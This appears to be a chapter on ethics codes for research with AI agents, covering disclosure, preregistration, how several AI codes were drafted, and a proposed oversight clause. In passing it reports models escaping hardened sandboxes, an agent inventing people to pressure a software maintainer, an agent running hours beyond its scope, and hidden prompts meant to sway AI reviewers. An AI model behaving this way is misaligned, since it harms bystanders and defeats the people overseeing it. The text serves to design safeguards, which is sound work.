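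Dual use is a harder problem, because the result itself may be dangerous. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack its training environment, the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines. Other laboratories could use these methods to test their own sandboxes, but an attacker could use them against any company with the same weakness.

Coordinated disclosure works well if the software's makers can repair the weakness, because the laboratory can publish the method afterwards. Until then, the laboratory can tell others which kind of barrier failed without explaining how it failed. But another team's model may find the same weakness, so secrecy is useful only if people use the time to repair it.

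Some dangerous results have no fix, so delaying publication does not make them safer. For example, an algorithm that predicts which chemicals are toxic, like the one in Stanford's ethics review, could help someone find poisons. Its designers could report how well it works and share the program only with researchers they have vetted.

For results too dangerous to publish, an outside expert with no stake in the team's reputation could examine the full work and say publicly whether the evidence supports the claims. Other scientists still could not build on the work or look for errors the expert missed.

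### Preregistering experiments with agents

Researchers can also mislead people by leaving out ordinary results. Suppose a team wants to show that an agent stays within its scope. The team tries 15 versions of the agent's instructions and reports only the one that worked best. Readers would not know that the agent did worse with the other 14.

If 15 versions each have a 5% chance of producing a false positive, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. Similar prompts give related results, so the real figure would often be lower, but still well above 5%.

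Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that preregistration should be standard practice in such experiments. Vaid used it in the study of cheating agents. Psychology adopted preregistration after a crisis of confidence. In a large replication project published in 2015, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

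To illustrate the problem for AI, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a later estimate. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for handling unusual answers produced 2,430 versions of the experiment. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the scale used, but the results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher who reported a convenient subset could have concluded that models are as prone to anchoring as people, or that they are not prone to it at all.

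Vaccaro's template, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, asks for the following commitments.

| Field | What researchers record in advance | Fault it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, randomness settings, limits on time, text and retries | Switching models, or giving one condition more time to think, after seeing results |
| Prompts | The complete text, word for word | Rewording until the expected result appears |
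| Pilot history | How many prompts and models the team tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses | Hiding a long search behind a tidy final design |
| Planned analysis | Main outcome, statistical test and decision rule, with exploratory analyses labelled | Presenting a chance finding as a prediction |
| Scoring and exclusions | How to treat refusals and unusable answers; the version and prompt of any AI judge | Dropping or rescoring inconvenient answers |
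| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt and setting to be compared | Testing six models and reporting the three that worked |
| Staged designs | Rules for changing the experiment, such as using harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90% | Inventing reasons for a change afterwards |
| Sharing and attestation | Which data and code the team will share; a statement that data collection has not begun | Registering a study whose results are already known |

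The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Experiments with human participants are expensive, which limits how many versions a team can try. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes the problem worse, because a team can search through hundreds of versions without anyone noticing. Vaccaro's argument is better, but it supports preregistering the main claims rather than every quick test.

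A dishonest team could run the whole experiment before registering it. Vaccaro acknowledges that the template can't stop this, but lying about pilot tests is riskier than not mentioning them, especially if the team has to share its raw outputs. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company's usage records could also show when the team first used a prompt.

Researchers should report the versions they abandoned even if they publish their code. Published code lets other people cheaply rerun the version that worked, but it does not reveal the abandoned ones, and reviewers are unlikely to have time to look for them.

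Critics also worry that preregistration would discourage unexpected discoveries, which matter a great deal in research on agents. For example, nobody would have registered the hypothesis that Mythos 5 would invent several people to pressure a software maintainer. Under the template, researchers can still report these findings if they label them as exploratory, and then test them in a new registered study.

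The remaining objections to preregistration are statistical. One is that it favours tests of a single hypothesis, but a team can equally well register an estimate or a prediction. Another is that any one combination of model and prompt is somewhat arbitrary, so Vaccaro suggests registering a range of combinations and a rule for summarising the results across them.

Vaccaro designed the template for behavioural experiments, and safety tests raise an extra difficulty. If a team publishes its exact prompts beforehand, the prompts may end up in the training data of the next model, which could then recognise the test. Registries such as the Open Science Framework let researchers file a dated plan and keep it private for a limited time, which would avoid most of this risk. A team testing agents could add a field to the plan stating who will contact any outsider the agent reaches, and by when.

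## How do interdisciplinary teams write and revise a code?

To add even one field to a template, somebody has to propose the wording, people from several professions have to accept it, and somebody has to publish the new version. The groups behind the main AI codes did this in quite different ways. The table compares four codes mentioned earlier and the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2018–19.

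| Code | Who wrote it | How they settled the wording | How outsiders could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles (2017) | Guests at a conference | Each principle needed the support of 90% of attendees | By signing the finished list |
| *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016–19) | Committees of experts, one for each topic | Each committee drafted its own chapter | By commenting on the drafts |
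| EU expert group's guidelines (2018–19) | 52 appointed experts | Negotiation within the group | By commenting on a draft, then trying out a checklist |
| Safer Agentic AI (2024) | 25 experts | A shared map of what helps and hinders safety | By commenting on a draft |
| EU living guidelines (2024–26) | A forum of governments and research organisations | Repeated revision | Through a permanent feedback form |

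### A vote on each principle

The Future of Life Institute began drafting the Asilomar principles from published reports on how society should manage AI. It merged overlapping recommendations into a list of principles and surveyed conference attendees before they arrived. At the conference, small groups reworked the wording. The institute then surveyed the attendees again and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported.

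Under this rule, slightly more than a tenth of the guests can block any principle, so vaguely worded principles are more likely to pass. Nearly everyone can accept that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI, even if they would disagree about whether an agent may send an email without approval.

Strong support for each principle also doesn't guarantee strong support for the whole list, so a threshold for each item can't show how many people would sign the complete code. If exactly 90% of the guests had supported each of the 23 principles, and their objections were independent, about 9% (0.9^23) would have supported all 23. The real figure was probably much higher, because some principles had nearly unanimous support and people who object to one principle often object to similar ones.

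### Committees and a missing chapter

IEEE divided the work among committees on subjects such as personal data, law and autonomous weapons. More than a hundred experts from universities, companies and governments produced the first draft in December 2016. They took comments by email until March 6, 2017, promised to publish them by April 10, and planned to discuss them at a meeting in Texas that June. A second draft came out in December 2017 and the first full edition in 2019. Publishing the comments is good practice because outsiders can check which ones the committees ignored.

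One of the original committees dealt with the safety of highly capable future systems. In 2016 it warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems gain autonomy, and that adding safety later may be difficult. The 2019 edition omits its chapter and two others, on autonomous weapons and extended reality. IEEE explains in the acknowledgements that it left them out "for timing reasons", because their review was unfinished.

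This subject was probably the closest of all the committees' subjects to research on agents, and it dropped out because of a deadline. Separate committees let specialists work quickly, and a late chapter does not hold up the others, but somebody has to check what the finished code no longer covers. IEEE could have printed the committee's list of unresolved issues in place of the chapter.

### The weighted-factors method

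For *Guidelines For Agentic AI Safety Volume 1* (Watson, Hessami and colleagues, 2024), the Safer Agentic AI group used a method that Hessami had developed in safety engineering. The group started from what makes agents safe or unsafe rather than from a list of values. It had used the same process for earlier standards and certifications.

The method has five steps. Suppose a panel applies it to keeping an agent within its scope.

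1. The panel agrees on one aim: the agent touches only permitted systems.
2. Members list drivers, which help to achieve the aim, and inhibitors, which work against it. A closed network is a driver, and an impossible task is an inhibitor.
3. They break each factor down in the same way. Regular network checks help to keep a network closed, and a shortage of staff makes the checks less likely.
4. They give each factor a weight for how strongly it affects the level above.
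5. They turn the most detailed factors into requirements that somebody can check.

The third step is especially useful for a mixed group. An engineer may focus on the network while a manager focuses on the staff who check it, and the map shows how the two are connected. Members can also disagree about one link without having to renegotiate the whole code.

The weights need more care. In a simple version, the panel could combine them into a score:

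score = Σ wᵢdᵢ − Σ vⱼhⱼ

Here dᵢ measures how fully a driver is present, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight. The inhibitors hⱼ and their weights vⱼ work the same way but reduce the score. Suppose the panel gives a closed network a weight of 0.5, a live monitor 0.3, a clear statement of scope 0.2 and an impossible task 0.4.

| Laboratory | Closed network | Live monitor | Clear scope | Impossible task | Score |
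|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1.0 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.3 |

Laboratory B scores higher than C, even though only B's agent can reach strangers, because a good monitor can offset an open network in the score. If the panel thinks nothing should offset an open network, it has to make a closed network a separate requirement for every laboratory before scoring.

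Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the panel gives a closed network a weight of 0.8 and the other half gives it 0.2, the average is 0.5, which nobody chose. A panel should publish the range of weights along with the average, so readers can see where members disagreed.

### What each discipline contributes

Suppose a group is discussing the sentence "Agents must remain under human control." An engineer would ask how quickly someone can stop the agent and how to test this. A lawyer would ask who has the duty and what counts as a breach. A philosopher would ask why control matters and whether anything could justify an exception. A social scientist might want to observe whether the person overseeing the agent still reads its alerts.

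These questions complement one another, but the professions also use words differently. Engineers can call a bridge trustworthy if it is unlikely to collapse. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the EU expert group, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. His own group had used the phrase in the title of its document. A drafting group can avoid some of these disagreements by defining its main terms before it writes any rules.

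Teams disagree more deeply about when compromise is acceptable. Engineers often have to trade one good thing for another, such as speed for safety, while many philosophers and human rights lawyers think some acts are wrong whatever the benefit. A team that never decides which approach applies to a given clause may discover the disagreement only when it has to approve the final text.

It can help a team to separate questions of fact from questions of value. The EU's standing ethics advisers, who published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* in November 2026, work in five stages: receiving a request, defining the question, gathering knowledge, drafting the advice, and delivering it. One body gathers the knowledge and another makes the recommendations. For a code on agents, the first body could establish how often monitors miss a violation, and the second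 could decide what miss rate is acceptable when strangers bear the risk.

### How the EU group dropped its "red lines"

In June 2018, the Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for ethics guidelines and policy and investment recommendations (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group published a draft of the guidelines on December 18 and took comments until February 1 (AlgorithmWatch, *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*), which gave the public about six weeks, including Christmas. The final text came out on April 8, 2019.

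Metzinger and a machine-learning expert from industry had the job of drafting red lines, things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by governments, and AI that people can no longer understand and control. According to Metzinger's article *Ethics washing made in Europe*, the group's chairman, a former president of Nokia, asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and others who wanted a more positive document then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well. Metzinger called the result ethical white-washing.

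Other evidence confirms part of this account. In slides for the European Parliament in March, Metzinger (2019) had already complained that the red lines were gone and that industry dominated the guidelines. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* did not find the term "red lines" in the final version, which instead discussed "concerns" and "tensions". It also counted 26 industry representatives, including lobbyists, among the group's 52 members, compared with four ethicists and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger with text that the group did not adopt, shared his disappointment.

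These facts show what the group removed and who its members were, but the explanation for the removal comes largely from Metzinger. Half of the group is not a majority, and he acknowledged that some of the people who wanted a positive vision were not from industry. Outsiders cannot easily check the members' interests. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release their declarations of independence because these contained personal data. It also reports that Access Now, a digital rights group that sat on the panel and criticised industry's dominance, receives money from technology companies.

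The group's defenders saw its mix of members as a strength. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who runs an industry association and helped lead the work on the guidelines' checklist, called the result a breakthrough by a very diverse group. She also favoured testing policies before making them final. Metzinger himself said the compromise was the best document of its kind in the world, although he was not proud of it.

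Another reply is that the guidelines kept a weaker red line: if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, developers should not go ahead with the system in that form. This rule covers cases nobody thought to list. But a company that wants to build the system can usually persuade itself that some trade-off is acceptable, and a list of forbidden uses leaves much less room for that.

Defenders can also argue that prohibitions belong in law, since nobody has to obey a voluntary guideline. Later events partly support them. In June 2019 the same group recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring since February 2025. But the Act does not cover military uses, including the weapons on Metzinger's list. Access Now acknowledged that the June recommendations had taken up some of its most pressing concerns, but still wanted clear red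 lines and means of enforcement. Two ethicists from the group later complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

Metzinger has the better case on red lines, because a voluntary code can state a prohibition years before lawmakers are ready to enforce it. Even if the majority was right to remove the red lines, it should have published the deleted text and its reasons. Readers would then have known that some experts thought AI beyond human control should be forbidden, and lawmakers could have judged the arguments.

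### Trying out a checklist

The guidelines contained an assessment list of questions to help organisations check whether an AI system met the group's seven requirements. The group began piloting the list on June 26, 2019, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*. More than 350 stakeholders took part, and the group published a revised list in July 2020.

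Piloting a list of assessment questions can reveal which ones are unclear or take too long to answer. It is less useful for showing whether the list protects anyone, because most of the people who try it are those it is meant to restrain. A company may call a question impractical because it doesn't want to answer it. Access Now warned that civil society organisations would need extra resources, and possibly money, to take part. Without that help, most of the feedback would come from organisations that can spare the staff.

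A group writing a code for agent research could test the draft on past incidents. It could give teams the plans for an agent test that went wrong, hide the outcome, and ask them to apply the draft. If few of them notice that the network is open or that nobody has told the agent its scope, the draft needs more work. The group should also include some plans that caused no trouble, to check that the draft doesn't lead people to object to everything.

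### Four versions of the EU living guidelines

The European Commission's living guidelines on generative AI in research have no final version, unlike the 2019 guidelines, which the group finished as a single document before moving on to other work. The European Research Area (ERA) Forum, which brings together national governments, the Commission and research organisations, developed the living guidelines because universities, funders and publishers were each issuing advice and researchers did not know which to follow.

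| Version | Main changes | Guidance on agents |
|---|---|---|
| First, March 2024 | Six recommendations for researchers, four each for research organisations and funders | None |
| Second, April 2025 | A box on the limitations of AI models; advice on environmental impact | None |
| Third, May 2026 | Warnings about other people's AI tools, such as meeting note-takers, and about hidden prompts in funding applications | None |
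| Fourth, October 2026 | A new structure; fuller advice on peer review and on judging funding proposals | Added |

The first two revisions were modest. The European Commission's *Updated guidance on generative AI in research* described the third version as a "targeted and technical" revision, and ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026) called it limited. One addition concerns hidden prompts, which are instructions that a person cannot see but an AI tool may follow, for example to give an application a better assessment. The European Commission advised funders to prohibit them.

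The fourth version followed five months later, 31 months after the first. According to the European Commission's *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026), it is the most comprehensive update so far. The Commission added guidance on agentic AI because tools are becoming more autonomous, which makes oversight, accountability and reliability more important. In the new introduction, it defines agents and asks researchers to consider what could go wrong, what is at stake and which safeguards are appropriate.

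The ERA Forum develops the changes, and anyone can suggest one through an online form. European Commission slides from October 2024 show that staff also drew on meetings, events and published research. They planned a targeted update for that autumn while "keeping in mind the political calendar", but the second version came out in April 2025. The third version describes the forum's process as collaborative but gives no rule for settling disagreements. Publishing a summary of the suggestions the forum rejected would make its decisions easier to follow.

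The principles behind the guidelines have changed very little. The first three versions share four principles from a European code on research integrity: reliability, honesty, respect and accountability. The guidelines have never been binding, and under the third version AI systems still cannot be authors. In the fourth, the European Commission says that AI does not change the principles of responsible research and that its recommendations are not new requirements. It also calls confidentiality "non-negotiable", the word that the chairman of Metzinger's group had wanted to remove in 2019.

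Keeping the principles fixed gives researchers some stability and works well for a question like authorship, but it works less well for agents. The first recommendation in every version makes researchers responsible for "scientific output". If an agent damages a stranger's server while gathering data, the damage is not scientific output, and the resulting paper may still be sound. Researchers also need to be responsible for what an agent does while producing a result.

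Small edits can also matter more than they appear to. The European Commission's first version had a separate rule in the main text against using fabricated material from generative AI, and the second moved that ban to a footnote. The Commission also changed "online" to "external" in a warning about uploading unpublished work to AI systems, so the warning no longer covers a university's own online tool. That change is sensible, but a researcher could easily miss it without a list of edits.

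Researchers also need to know which version applied when they did their work. The Commission's download link for the second version now leads to the fourth. *Verona Declaration on the Use of Generative AI in Computing Research* (Zerbato, 2026) has a better arrangement, which includes a promise of stable versions that people can cite and an open invitation to suggest changes. An ethics board could record the version it used when it approved a study. If a later version adds a safety rule, the board should apply it to studies already under way, because an earlier approval doesn't make bystanders any safer. The board can limit new paperwork requirements to new studies.

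### Who is missing?

The groups that write codes leave out different people. The EU expert group had many industry members but few ethicists. The Asilomar guests came by invitation. The ERA Forum represents governments and research organisations, so it has more reason to consider authors and peer reviewers than to consider a shopkeeper who receives an agent's emails. The 25 members of the Safer Agentic AI group could not represent everyone whom agents affect, although Watson and colleagues welcomed comments from any reader.

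Poorer countries are missing from much of the field. In their 2019 survey of 84 guidelines, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found that the United States and Britain had produced more than a third of them, and that no African or South American country had issued its own. IEEE's first draft drew on Aristotle's idea of human flourishing, and the 2019 edition added Confucian, Shinto and Ubuntu ethics. These additions broadened the document's ideas but did not in themselves give people from those traditions a vote. Someone from a country where few small organisations can afford security staff might question a rule that relies on victims to notice an intrusion.

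Comment periods do not solve this problem, because people can respond only if they know that a draft exists, understand the language it is written in and have time to comment. The maintainer of a small software project is unlikely to read a draft ethics code on AI evaluations until an agent has attacked the project.

Bystanders are the most important group missing from the teams that draft codes for agent research. A drafting group could recruit several people whom earlier experiments affected, such as a software maintainer, a forum moderator and someone who runs a small company's computers. It should pay them for their time, as companies pay their own representatives, and bring them in before it writes the first draft, while they can still influence which problems the code covers.

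A group may lack people who run experiments, as well as people who want a stricter code. If no member runs experiments, the group may ask for checks that no university can afford. People who think a whole line of research should stop are also useful members, even if they lose every vote, because they will notice assumptions that everyone else shares.

### Redrafting a clause on human oversight

The first three versions of the EU living guidelines hold researchers responsible for their output, a duty "underpinned by the notion of human agency and oversight". This wording fits almost any project, but it gives a team testing an agent almost no practical steps to follow.

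OpenAI's failure of September 20, 2026 shows that a requirement for human oversight can be met without the agent being stopped quickly. A person was checking within minutes of the agent's contact with an outside chatbot, but the job still ran for hours.

A drafting group might first write, "A person must be able to stop the agent at any time." This is better, but someone at OpenAI could have believed it was true that morning. The rule doesn't require anyone to show that they can stop the agent. It also doesn't specify which person must be able to stop it, or how long stopping may take.

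The group could borrow from the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI to choose the person. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must allocate four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code also requires them to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. In a university, a committee could provide oversight, one researcher could own the risk, technical staff could run the monitor, and someone outside the team could check that these arrangements work.

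The redrafted clause could read:

> Before any run starts, the head of the laboratory names an owner and a deputy. One of them is on call whenever an agent is running, and either may stop any run without asking permission. If an agent acts outside its scope, the software pauses every run in that environment within 60 seconds and keeps them paused until the owner records a reason to continue. Before each batch of runs, and after any change to the model or sandbox, someone outside the team stages a harmless violation without warning. If the runs do not pause in time, the batch does not start. The safety committee reviews this clause by June 1, 2027, and within 14 days of any real violation or failed test. If it misses a deadline, no new runs may start.

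The 60-second limit starts when the agent acts, not when a person decides to stop it, so the laboratory needs an automatic pause. OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision, which suggests that a large company can meet the limit. A university might need longer at first, in which case it should record the time it can meet and choose experiments in which an agent could do little harm before the pause.

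Researchers would probably object to the false alarms. If the monitor wrongly pauses 1% of 500 runs, the owner has to handle five pauses, which takes less than two hours at 20 minutes each. At a false alarm rate of 20%, the pauses would take more than 33 hours, and the owner would soon start approving everything without looking. The committee should therefore count false alarms as well as violations when it reviews the clause.

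A lawyer in the group might worry that the owner will become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little control over. To avoid this, the owner needs a budget, enough working hours to be on call, and the power to stop a run.

Passing the staged violation test once proves little, just as a monitor that catches a few planted violations may still miss others. The clause therefore requires a test before every batch, and the laboratory should keep all the results.

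The clause would not have prevented the September incident, because an agent can send a message in much less than a minute. If the pause had worked, the clause would have cut the agent's time outside its limits from hours to about a minute. The closed network has to prevent the first message, and it needs a separate clause with its own owner and test.
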